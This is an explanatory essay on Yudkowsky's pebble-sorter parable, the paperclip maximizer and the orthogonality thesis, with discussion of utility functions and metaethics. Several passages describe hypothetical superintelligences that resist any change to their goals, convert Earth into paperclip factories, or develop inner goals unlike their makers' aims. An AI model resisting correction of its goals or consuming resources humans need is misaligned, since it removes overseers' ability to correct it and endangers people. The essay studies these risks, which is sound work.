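# Aliens that care only about sorting pebbles: arbitrary goals, bargaining, and whether intelligence brings shared values

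## The pebble sorters and other agents with one strange goal

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Writers in the field often reason about imaginary agents that want something humans find pointless. The best known wants paperclips, and others want heaps of pebbles, tiny cubes of titanium, or a count of the grains of sand on an island. The strictest version is a single-quantity agent, whose preferences depend on only one measurable thing, such as the number of paperclips. The pebble sorters have the fullest story of these agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, invented them in August 2008 for a short parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*.

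### The parable

A species of unknown origin cares only about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members cannot explain what makes a heap correct, though they simply know with small heaps, such as those of 23 or 29 pebbles. Their philosophers hold that the only good reason to eat, mate or work is to sort more pebbles.

The sorters have trouble judging larger heaps. Three thousand years ago a ruler named Biko built a heap of 91 and declared it correct, and his admirers built more. As they lost power over the next few centuries, educated sorters came to feel that 91 was wrong. The sorters eventually scattered every heap of that size, including Biko's original, which was made of 91 different gemstones. They felt flashes of regret because some of the heaps were great works of art, but nobody has seriously defended 91 since.

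Much later two countries, Y'ha-nthlei and Y'not'ha-nthlei, went to war over heaps of 1957 pebbles and used the planet's first nuclear weapons. The war ended when a philosopher from Y'not'ha-nthlei set a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The argument was so persuasive that even the holdouts agreed to stop building 1957s, at least for a while. (Which country held out depends on the edition. In the 2008 post it is the philosopher's own; in the book version of *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* it is the enemy.)

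Some philosophers, the Heap Relativists, conclude from these disputes that nothing makes 91 really incorrect. They think opinion about heaps has drifted at random, and that people in each age see progress only because they condemn whatever differs from their own views. Most sorters consider this a philosophy of despair, but when an opponent answers "But… 13!", the Relativists reply that finding 13 persuasive is another convention.

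The sorters are about to build AI that can improve itself. The Relativists object that such machines would not be sorters and might settle on heaps of 8, so they want a bomb strapped to every computer. Most sorters find the worry ridiculous. They think a mind with a planet-sized brain would see at once which heaps are correct, and that a mind that favoured 8 would be too stupid to threaten anyone. Even if Biko had built an AI and told it to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, they are sure it would notice the error once it grew clever enough and rewrite itself to prefer 101 or 103.

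History seems to support them, since richer and better educated civilisations have agreed on larger and larger heaps. The sorters' nearest evolutionary cousins, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of 2 and 3 and occasionally 9, which the sorters consider stupid, and fish make no heaps at all. So the sorters keep throwing algorithms together on big computers until some kind of intelligence emerges, and the parable ends there.

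### The rule the sorters cannot state

Every heap the sorters accept has a prime number of pebbles: a number above 1 that divides evenly only by 1 and itself. The numbers 7, 13, 23, 29, 101 and 103 are all prime. The rejected heaps all break into factors:

- 91 = 7 × 13
- 1957 = 19 × 103
- 8 = 2 × 2 × 2
- 9 = 3 × 3

The point of "But… 13!" is that anyone can lay out 91 pebbles as seven rows of thirteen with none left over. Biko's mistake is easy to make, since 91 is odd, does not end in 5 and is not a multiple of 3. The philosopher who ended the war had put the two factors of 1957 side by side. Someone who tries the primes in order on 1957 has to go as far as 19, the eighth prime, before one divides it. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding them takes a search that gets longer as the heap gets bigger. That fits the sorters' history pretty well, since they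 fight about large heaps and one good demonstration can settle the fight.

Yudkowsky never mentions primes in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, and some of the first readers missed them. One commenter noticed the pattern only after another reader pointed it out. A second commenter found it hard to believe that a species with computers could have failed to find such a simple rule. Someone replied that readers would have missed a harder rule too.

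The sorters' intuitions follow a fixed rule that they don't know, so the Relativists are mistaken about the random drift. Giving up 91 was a real correction, although no sorter could have said what it corrected. The sorters credit the correction to intelligence alone, which leads them to the wrong conclusion about their machines. It also required a prior wish for prime heaps, and an intelligent machine might lack that wish. Although the despised Relativists are wrong about the drift, they are the only sorters with a sound warning about AI.

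The sorters' ignorance of primes also makes it harder to program a machine to sort for them. A sorter who knew about primes could write the test in a few lines of code. The actual sorters would have to give the machine a list of approved sizes, including any mistakes like Biko's, or hope that it somehow picks up their intuition. One commenter argued instead that a superintelligent machine would easily work out that the sorters mean primes, so as long as they programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never build 8, 9 or 1957. The machine surely would work that out, but the argument also assumes that the sorters can make it *want* whatever they mean by "correct", and people who throw algorithms together at random have no idea how to do that.

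### Utility functions, final goals and instrumental goals

Some vocabulary from decision theory shows more exactly what is wrong with the sorters' hopes for Biko's machine. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the agent's choices maximise the expected number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the standard formula for the expected utility of an act $A$:

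$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$, and $P_A(o)$ is the probability of that outcome if the agent does $A$. The agent multiplies the two for each possible outcome, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total.

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of prime heaps standing at nightfall. It can stay home and sort the pebbles it has, which gives 3 heaps for certain. Or it can take a cart to the quarry, which gives 6 heaps with probability 0.6, or only 1 heap if the road is bad, with probability 0.4. The expected utility of going is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4, which is more than 3, so the agent goes.

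The prime heaps are the agent's final goal, something it wants for its own sake. Using the cart is an instrumental goal, something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. If rain cuts the chance of a good trip to 0.3, the trip is worth only 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5, and the agent leaves the cart in the shed, though it still wants heaps as much as before. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) uses "terminal value" to mean a final goal and gives a medical example. A man wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to raise her chance of surviving pneumonia from 0.3 to 0.9. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it to her but would still want her to live.

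Biko's followers had correct heaps as their final goal. They built heaps of 91 because they believed that 91 was correct, and they stopped when they no longer believed it. The imaginary machine has heaps of 91 as its final goal. It can learn that 91 is 7 × 13 and predict that every educated sorter will be appalled, but neither fact changes the value its utility function assigns to a heap of 91. The sorters expect the machine to change its mind as their ancestors did, but they overlook that their ancestors changed a belief and kept their final goal.

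A utility function also has to specify exactly what the parable can leave vague. With 30 pebbles, an agent that maximizes the number of prime heaps will make fifteen heaps of 2, while one that maximizes the size of its largest prime heap will make a heap of 29 and leave one pebble over. Both agents care only about primes, but the sorters admire large heaps and would presumably see little value in making fifteen heaps of 2.

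An agent's decisions depend on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on which is better. In the cart example, suppose 6 heaps had a utility of 4 instead of 6. The agent would still rank 6 heaps above 3 and 3 above 1, but the trip at its original odds would now be worth 2.8, so the agent would stay home. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an umbrella and a chance of rain.) The choice of scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding 7 to each changes no decision. A pebble agent's 10 and a human's 10 therefore have no common unit, which is a problem when the two want to divide something fairly.

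Decision theorists today mostly take utility to measure preference, though Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used the word to mean pleasure. In the modern sense, an agent can have a utility function over pebbles without enjoying anything.

### Paperclips and nests

The paperclip maximizer, an agent that picks whatever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, is about five years older than the pebble sorters. The earliest known mention is a March 2003 remark by Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, about a mind devoted to making paperclips endlessly. That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented a conference paper with the same example, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). The paper describes a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal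 is to make paperclips and which resists any attempt to change that goal. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories and then begins converting space too. Bostrom presumably wrote the paper some months before the conference, so it is unclear who had the idea first.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the paperclip story. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a different failure, in which the makers aim at one goal but the machine internally develops another that looks random to a human. Alignment researchers call the first an outer alignment failure and the second an inner one. Because so many readers thought the story was about a badly worded order for paperclips, a community wiki now titles its entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The squiggles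 are paperclip-shaped molecules that nobody would order. According to the entry, paperclips suited the example because they seem harmless and stir no feelings. The entry also lists variants with nobler goals. A machine that wants to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporising all humans, and one that wants smiles could reshape everyone's face.

Yudkowsky returned to pebble sorting within weeks of the parable. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (September 2008) describes a game that sets human lives against paperclips, and one possible opponent is "an alien that only cares about sorting pebbles". This description leaves out the parable's philosophers, wars and art and keeps only the preference. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used prime numbers again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this time with birdlike aliens who feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number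 of stones. These Correct-Nest aliens also joke and have favourite flavours of bird seed. In the book's online supplement, *Orthogonality*, one of them thinks that love and friendship might well turn up in other evolved species.

### A people, a machine and a mixed mind

Discussions of these examples often fail to distinguish between a people with a strange passion, a machine that maximises a count, and an agent with many goals, one of which is strange. What is true of one may not be true of the others.

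The sorters in Yudkowsky's parable reason, quarrel and change their minds. They also seem to have feelings, since they regret the lost artworks and the Relativists enjoy shocking their neighbours. Their official doctrine is that only correct heaps matter, but an agent that wanted nothing else would scatter a beautiful, incorrect heap of 91 without regret. The sorters may therefore not be single-quantity agents in the strict sense. Yudkowsky uses them to let readers see, from outside, a people who think any clever mind would discover their values. One early commenter drew the practical lesson that someone who believes in an objective morality may build an AI carelessly, trusting it to find the right answer by itself.

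*Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?*, a forum question from February 2026, asks whether a creature with one fixed want could be sentient at all. It argues that people value wanting itself most deeply, while the particular things they want keep changing. Readers voted the question down as muddled, and nobody really answered it. Human wants do change, but that is weak evidence about every possible mind that feels.

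The doubt doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, because Yudkowsky stipulates that it feels neither pain nor pleasure, even when someone betrays it. It only outputs actions that lead to more paperclips. Yudkowsky added this stipulation for that game, whereas Bostrom's 2003 paper leaves open whether an artificial mind would have an inner life. Such a machine illustrates that great ability can exist without any human value, and that a machine can kill without malice, by using up what humans need to live. It can also be stranger than an alien that evolved. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an evolved creature would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, and a social one might resent cheats and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of that for its own sake, and its one goal could be to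 count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

The Correct-Nest aliens have many goals, and only the one about stones is odd. They show that a value can baffle outsiders and still belong to a mind that is otherwise easy to recognise. Humans are probably like this too. One of the main arguments in the 2003 paper is that an agent with a single clear top goal has good reason to refuse any change to it, because after the change it would no longer work for that goal. Bostrom grants that this need not apply to people, whose motivation he describes as a tangle of competing drives, possibly with no top goal at all. For the same reason, it need not apply to the Correct-Nest aliens.

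All of these agents raise two questions. The first is whether a mind with such a goal could be highly intelligent, or whether enough intelligence would lead it to a more sensible goal, as the sorters assume. Alignment writers use the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second question is whether humans could strike a bargain with such a mind and trust it to keep its side. A trader can offer the Correct-Nest aliens bird seed, and perhaps company, as well as stones, but can offer the paperclip maximizer only paperclips or whatever helps to make them.

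## What it means to call a goal arbitrary

Many readers expect a clever pebble sorter to come to care about something more sensible than heaps, much as the sorters expect a clever machine to come to make sensible heaps. Each group feels that the goal it finds strange is arbitrary. Calling a goal arbitrary can mean at least four things here: that its holder could change it at will, that it arose by historical accident, that it would not appeal to every mind, or that it is a mistake. Pebble sorting is arbitrary in some of these senses but not others, and so are humour and kindness.

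### Vanilla bird seed

In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the word "arbitrary" through a conversation between two of their Correct-Nest aliens. A girl-bird says she would be surprised to meet aliens with a sense of humour. Alarmed, a boy-bird asks whether she thinks their nests are arbitrary too. She answers that he loves vanilla bird seed and could not will himself to prefer chocolate, so his taste is not arbitrary in the sense of being up to him.

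A pebble sorter cannot simply decide to admire a heap of 8, just as a human cannot decide to find a joke funny. Nor can a parent stop loving a child for an afternoon because it would be convenient. Kindness is a little easier to change, since people do harden themselves or learn patience, but this usually takes years and some further reason for wanting to.

It is fairer to call the sorters' goal a historical accident. In the parable, their passion may have started with runaway sexual selection, in which a trait and the preference for it drive each other to extremes, or it may be a work of art that more powerful minds made and then abandoned. The girl-bird thinks her people's humour evolved by a convoluted route that most species would never take. Yudkowsky made a similar guess in 2008. He thought laughter was probably much rarer than compassion, which might be common among evolved species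 because humans are not the only ones who would benefit from cooperation. Only the sorters' concern with primes is accidental, since thirteen would be prime even if nothing had ever evolved.

Some philosophers argue that an accidental origin discredits a value, using what they call evolutionary debunking arguments. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that he took the pill should stop trusting the belief, although it could still be true by coincidence, as it is for one species of baobab. Debunkers say that evolution similarly gave humans their moral beliefs regardless of whether those beliefs were true. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, rejects the best-known versions, which start from the premise that natural selection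 did not favor true moral beliefs, but he thinks a different version succeeds. He suspects that the human moral outlook reflects arbitrary facts about our ancestry, just as a whale's tail is horizontal because whales descend from land animals.

These arguments apply to beliefs. A sorter who believes that 91 is correct has reason to doubt it after learning that the belief comes from Biko's prestige. The wish to have correct heaps is harder to debunk, since a wish does not have to match any fact. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette. Showing that table manners would have been different in another history does not refute them, because everyone already thinks that people's attitudes settle what counts as good manners. So an accidental origin threatens kindness only if being kind involves a belief about something that would hold whatever anyone felt.

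All three goals are arbitrary in the third sense, failing to appeal to every mind, if a mind like the paperclip maximizer is possible. The girl-bird says that aliens could learn to calculate which jokes her people find funny, but the calculation would not make them laugh. Similarly, humans can test a heap of pebbles for factors and feel nothing about the result. The boy-bird hopes that rich, star-faring aliens would give themselves a sense of humour anyway, since it would cost them only a tiny part of their wealth. She replies that they would give humour no priority at all, not merely a low one, and that if they looked for new goals, they would choose ones that served the strange purposes they already had.

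Yudkowsky thinks heaps still feel more arbitrary than kindness because people call a thing arbitrary when they expect it to come with a justification and cannot find one. If someone gives the probability of life on Mars as 6.203 × 10⁻²³, the listener wants to know why it is that number, but would not ask this about "less than 1%". A human who hears of a life devoted to heaps of 13 looks for a reason and finds none, but few humans feel that a reason is missing when someone drags a child off a railway track. A sorter would feel that a reason was missing for the rescue and not for the heap, so the feeling is poor evidence about which of them is making a mistake.

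### What Yudkowsky means by "right"

Calling the sorters' goal a mistake requires a standard that the goal violates. This is a matter for metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Yudkowsky set out his view in a series of blog posts in August 2008, the same month as the parable. He thinks that "right" names a particular standard, which concerns things humans care about, such as people's lives, happiness and freedom, and that the sorters' "correct" names a different one. To keep the two apart, he puts a "p" in front of the sorters' versions of moral words. Splitting a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19 is p-right and p-important, but pointless to a human.

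On this account, a human and a sorter who understand each other have nothing left to dispute. Both can agree that a heap of 38 is p-wrong and that scattering it does nobody any good. The girl-bird makes the same argument about nests. Her people by nature ask which numbers are correct, and it is true that thirteen is correct and nine is not. Aliens who never ask that question are not giving a different answer, just as an alien without humour would not prove that no joke is funny.

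Yudkowsky treats "right" as having a fixed meaning, like "prime", so what is right does not depend on what humans happen to want. If humans came to enjoy cruelty, cruelty would not become right; humans would have stopped caring about what is right. Someone who rescues a child does so for the child's sake, and the fact that humans typically rescue children is no part of the justification.

One of the August posts, *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, gives two conditions for a real disagreement. The two sides must be talking about the same thing, and it must be possible to be wrong about it. A paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer fail the first condition. They may fight over a factory, but neither holds an opinion that the other denies.

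Yudkowsky wrote the post in reply to the philosopher Richard Chappell, who thought this account left no room for ordinary moral argument. Suppose Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob means only that his own standard forbids abortion, Sally has no reason to deny it, yet the two plainly disagree.

Yudkowsky answers that Bob cannot tell what his own standard forbids just by inspecting it. He compares a moral standard to a tiny program with an enormous output. One Turing machine (an idealised computer that writes symbols on a tape) has only six states and two symbols, but it prints about 4.64 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it halts, and nobody could guess that number from a glance at its rules. Bob might have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive, or he might have settled on a definition of a person while he was confused about consciousness. His religious upbringing might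 also still bias his judgement, although he rejects its influence and thinks he is free of it. Sally can point out any of these errors without appealing to a standard that Bob does not share.

### Wrong about 91

Biko's heap fits this account well. Like Bob, the sorters could not immediately tell how their own standard applied to 91. Some of Biko's followers presumably admired the heap because he was powerful, though few would have said that power makes a heap correct. Later sorters rejected the heap by their own standard, without relying on any human value.

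For several centuries the sorters' verdicts fitted the rule "prime, or exactly 91" better than they fitted "prime". Anyone who says the sorters were wrong about 91 has to treat what they would conclude after better arguments as a truer guide to their standard than what they said at the time. This seems fair with primes, since every good argument in the story supports the same rule. But with human morality, two people could start with much the same feelings, hear equally good arguments in a different order and settle on different rules. It would then be unclear what either of them had been mistaken about.

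Yudkowsky allows for something close to this. If Bob's and Sally's standards turned out to differ irreconcilably, as they would if one of them were a paperclip maximizer, the two would mistakenly believe that they disagreed. He considers this an extreme thing to say about a fellow human. He argues that even a psychopath shares a standard with other people if the psychopath would choose to take a cure after learning all the facts. It is an empirical question how many would take it, so the reply to Chappell rests partly on a guess about human psychology.

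### Is this relativism?

The Heap Relativists were wrong about the heap of 91 pebbles. A more careful relativist can grant that this heap fails the sorters' standard, and that cruelty fails the human one, but deny that either standard is better except by its own measure. One early reader of *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* took this position, arguing that even if primeness explains the sorters' judgements, they have no particular reason to use that test instead of another. On this reader's view, an AI that builds non-prime heaps is a danger only from the sorters' subjective point of view.

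Yudkowsky thinks this relativist is looking for a judge who has no standard, and that no such judge is possible. He thinks humans are better than the sorters because humans, unlike the sorters, care about sentient lives. He adds that "whatever anyone wants is right" would itself be a moral theory, and a bad one, with no special authority over the others.

Several readers in 2008 told him that this was relativism anyway. They pointed out that the theory is symmetrical, because a sorter could put a p in front of every moral word in it and publish the result as a defence of heaps, with each step intact. One of them added that people want morality in order to settle conflicts between groups with different interests. If humans and sorters share no standard, the side with the bigger guns or the side that builds AI first will win.

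The symmetry between the two species is real, and Yudkowsky accepts it. Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "relativist". He is one, or close to one, if the word means someone who denies that there are neutral grounds for choosing one standard over another, but not if it means someone who thinks "cruelty is wrong" becomes false when the speaker starts to like cruelty. It doesn't follow that humans may drop kindness whenever they like, since they would judge that proposal by the values they already have. A stronger objection is that if the two species have no moral disagreement, they also have no moral argument to use on each other, and would have to bargain or fight.

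Another reader tried to distinguish human morality from pebble sorting in a discussion of *The Bedrock of Morality*, also posted that August. The reader suggested that human morality approximates mathematical truths about cooperation and well-being, much as human counting approximates truths about numbers. Someone who watches sheep enter a fold and recites "one, two, seventeen, six" is not counting, and by the same reasoning a creature devoted to prime heaps is not doing morality. But a sorter could learn all these truths about cooperation and well-being and use them to get more heaps built. The sorters already have an economy and presumably sign treaties, and they cooperate in these ways for the sake of pebbles.

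### Blades of grass and future Tuesdays

A moral realist thinks some moral truths are stance-independent, meaning they do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. *Debate Morality Is Objective*, a forum post defending realism, contrasts such truths with the taste of ice cream, which one person may find tasty and another may not, without either being in error. For a realist, the sorters are wrong about much more than 91, because they are missing a reason to care about suffering that exists even if no sorter ever feels it.

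Philosophers argued about such people long before the parable. The American philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book that first appeared in 1971, imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on lawns. The man is clever and earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls would first look for some other explanation, such as a neurotic dislike of company. But if the man really enjoys this and nothing else, and there is no way to change him, Rawls concludes that a life built around counting grass is good for him. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life that it would be rational for that person to choose, which leaves him no ground for calling the goal itself a mistake. (He treats justice separately, so the man still may not fence off the park.)

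In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain next Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational because the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain less. If Parfit is right, a final goal can be irrational in itself, even when its holder has made no mistake about facts or means.

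That verdict does not follow from the expected utility formula. Suppose the Tuesday operation causes 9 units of pain and the Wednesday one 3, and let the man's utility be minus the total pain on all days except Tuesday. Then the Tuesday operation has a utility of 0 and the Wednesday one −3, so he is consistent in choosing Tuesday. In Parfit's own version, though, the man minds pain in the usual way once Tuesday arrives, so he can lose money by acting on his preferences. On Monday he would pay a coin to swap the Wednesday operation for the Tuesday one. On Tuesday morning he would pay another to swap back, leaving him with the Wednesday operation he started with and two fewer coins.

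Sharon Street, an American philosopher, defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She calls such agents "ideally coherent eccentrics", meaning people with bizarre values who contradict neither themselves nor the facts. Chappell replied the same year in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. As he recounts her argument, Street distinguishes a man whose Tuesday self conflicts with his other selves from one who stays indifferent even during the pain. The second man, Indy, becomes detached every Tuesday, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, and regards pain as a Buddhist monk might regard the heat of burning coals. Once readers picture him this way, he seems less obviously irrational. For Street, what matters to an agent depends on the values it happens to have, and strange values need not be errors.

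Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. Indy prefers to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, and in a dungeon with no calendar he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding the pain. To test whether he is indifferent to the suffering itself, Chappell offers him two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would make him suffer intensely, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. The Wednesday session would be only moderately bad. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit said.

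This weakens the Indy example more than it weakens Street's general view. She could call the man who picks the Tuesday session very strange and still deny that he has made an error. After that, the two sides have little but intuition to go on. The single-quantity agent is an easier example for her anyway, because it cares only about the number of heaps and makes no exceptions. Parfit's man seems irrational partly because he minds pain on the other six days, so he needs some reason for treating Tuesday differently.

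Parfit, Street and Yudkowsky would describe a sorter with a toothache differently. The sorters' official doctrine is that the pain matters only if it slows down the sorting. Parfit would say that the sorter has a reason to see a dentist, regardless of the effect on the heaps. Street would agree only if minding the pain follows from the sorter's own values. On Yudkowsky's account, the pain is bad and it would be right to relieve it, but it is not p-bad (bad by the sorters' standard), and a sorter who ignores it makes no p-mistake. Street and Yudkowsky could agree on every fact about this sorter, but they disagree about whether the standard for a word like "reason" depends on the agent or is always the human one.

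### What the parable leaves open

A realist has to explain how humans came to see the moral truth. Chappell, himself a realist, acknowledges the problem in *Knowing What Matters*. We can imagine aliens who sincerely think that suffering is good in itself and who find humans bizarre for denying something so obvious. His answer to Street in *Moral Lottery* (2011) is that we should judge a species' moral reliability by how its members behave rather than mainly by abstract facts about its origins. If they are sympathetic and care about the well-being of other sentient beings, they are probably on the right track, whatever made them that way.

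The sorters, who fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 pebbles, would do badly on Chappell's test. But a sorter could apply the same test to humans and mark them down for being willing to leave nine pebbles in a pile. A realist who already trusts human values can use the test to judge strangers, but it will not reassure anyone who doubts those values.

Parfit's position in the debate in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of essays by his critics, is that nothing matters unless there are objective truths about what people have reason to want and do. The girl-bird would presumably reply that nests already matter enough to her people.

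The sorters are of limited use against moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces one argument against realism to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who inferred from people's disagreement about what is good that nothing is good by nature. If Yudkowsky is right that sorters and humans do not disagree, the sorters cannot serve as an example in that argument. They can still raise the worry that human values are accidental, since humans might have evolved to care about heaps.

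Yudkowsky also built a metaethical assumption into the story. The sorters' judgements follow a hidden rule, but nothing makes prime heaps worth building. Most readers readily accept this about pebbles. A moral realist can accept it too and reply that suffering is different, because there really is a reason to prevent it. The parable doesn't argue against that reply. It only depicts sorters who would be just as confident that there really is a reason to build prime heaps.

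The warning about AI holds whether or not morality has an objective basis. One of the parable's first commenters thought it might have one, but had never believed that most minds could find it. Another feared that machines might arrive at a morality with careful duties to other machines and none to humans, much as many people have thought they owe nothing to animals. A moral realist who wanted to trust the machine would also have to claim that it will find the true morality, that this morality protects humans, and that the machine will act on it.

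## The argument that a brilliant mind could want only pebbles

The sorters expect any mind with a planet-sized brain to see which heaps are correct. People often expect something similar of machines. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that an AI system that performs better will also be more moral. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, contradicts both expectations. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, a possible agent could sit at almost any point on the graph.

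Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He chose the word over "rationality" because some philosophers think a rational agent must also have sensible goals. Parfit may be right that it is irrational to ignore one's pains on future Tuesdays, but a man who ignores them can still be an excellent planner, which is all Bostrom's argument requires.

### Possible, and no more twisted than its goal

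The thesis is false if taken literally. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) lists some exceptions before defending a narrower version. An agent that wants above all to be less capable will not stay highly intelligent for long. An agent also cannot function if writing down its goal would take five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. Armstrong claims that, apart from such cases, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. For machines that people could build, he defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals extremely little.

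The thesis also has exceptions among very simple minds, which Bostrom notes may lack the memory for a complicated goal. One commenter on the forum post *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* thinks a similar point kills the thesis "stone-dead", because some goals do not fit into a crude picture of the world. This does rule out some complicated goals for simple minds, but it has no bearing on the case that worries people, which is a brilliant mind with a simple goal.

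*Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky and others, distinguishes two forms of the claim. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips for their own sake. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be complicated, inefficient or twisted, and that its thinking is difficult only to the extent that getting paperclips is difficult. Suppose a paperclip maximizer could keep going only because a blind spot stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not have this handicap and would do better. In that case, the strong form would be false even though the weak form was true.

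Neither form predicts what engineers will build. Arguments about the dangers of AI often need only a modest version. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, uses the premise that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power.

### Paid by the paperclip

The main argument for the thesis starts from a job offer. Strange aliens come to Earth and credibly promise a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. Yudkowsky's argument from there has three premises and a conclusion:

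1. If aliens paid us per paperclip, we could plan well for paperclips.
2. That planning answers only factual questions: how many paperclips would this policy produce, and which policy would produce a lot of them?
3. The same planning could drive a mind's actions without any payment.
4. So an equally able mind could want paperclips for their own sake.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. To make paperclips, humans would study steel and build factories, and they would remember to eat because they need food to keep working. They would not give up just because paperclips are dull. *Orthogonality* has a similar example of someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person may find the cubes boring but will not switch to something else unless it also feeds the family.

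Simple arithmetic illustrates the second premise. For a paperclip maximizer, the expected utility of an act is the expected number of paperclips. For a worker who earns $w$ dollars per paperclip and cares only about expected earnings, it is that number multiplied by $w$. Multiplying every option by $w$ doesn't change their ranking, so the two always make the same choice. Suppose $w$ is one million, and one plan gives 10 paperclips for certain while another gives 30 with probability 0.5 and otherwise none. The maximizer compares 10 expected paperclips with 15, the worker compares 10 million dollars with 15 million, and both choose the second plan. A real worker might well take the certain 10 million, because the first million is worth more to most people than the thirtieth. But that worker has still calculated the same expected numbers of paperclips, and the second premise is about that calculation.

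The third premise is where most of the trouble lies. The authors of the supplement put it in terms of wiring: if one mind can calculate how to make titanium cubes, another can have the same calculations hooked directly to its actions. Armstrong has a construction for anyone who suspects that the payment is doing something essential. Put the employer and the employee into one machine. One part measures how many paperclips exist and rewards or punishes the other part, which does all the clever work. The employee still wants only its reward, but the machine as a whole behaves as if it wanted paperclips, and nobody had to make it any stupider. (Armstrong also has a version with a gun. A gun at your head changes what you do, but does not lower your intelligence.)

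Another of his constructions separates the factual questions from the goal. It connects an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world, to a machine of roughly human ability that wants prime heaps. The second machine asks the Oracle what would follow from each of its options and picks the one that leads to the most heaps. Together they form a superintelligent pebble agent, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible also has to think that nobody could build an Oracle, or that the Oracle would stop answering once it learned how its answers were being used.

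Trade with a strange alien is therefore evidence for the thesis. To do business with the pebble sorters, a human merchant would have to learn which heaps they accept, find pebbles they cannot reach, and deliver heaps of 103 on time. The merchant can do this well while thinking heaps are ridiculous. The skill evidently does not depend on sharing the customer's values, and there is no obvious reason it would disappear in a mind that did share them. Likewise, a sorter who nursed human children in return for gravel would show that a mind can plan well for human welfare without caring about it.

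### Goals that no payment could buy

Some goals fail at the first premise. One of Yudkowsky's examples is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is contradictory, like a sorter wanting a prime heap with an even number of pebbles greater than two. Another is consistent but hopeless. The goal is to make the universe's entire quantum state come out as 0 as often as possible when scrambled by SHA-512, a standard procedure that turns any data into a 512-bit number. No fee would help anyone do that. But an impossible goal limits what a mind can achieve more than what it can want. Armstrong points out that an intelligent mind could still have the goal of disproving a basic rule of logic, since mathematicians have occasionally tried to show that classical logic is inconsistent.

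For each goal, the thesis requires only one design that works, so a given design need not suit every goal. For example, AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, maximises only a reward signal that it receives through its senses, and it would be hard to make it pursue diamonds out in the world.

Yudkowsky counts a goal as difficult only to the extent that it is hard to find actions that bring about the outcome. If paperclips were easy to make but a clever mind found it unusually hard to *go on wanting them*, this would be evidence against the thesis. Without this rule, defenders could excuse every failure by calling the goal difficult, and the strong form of the thesis would be true by definition.

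### The size of the space, and Hume

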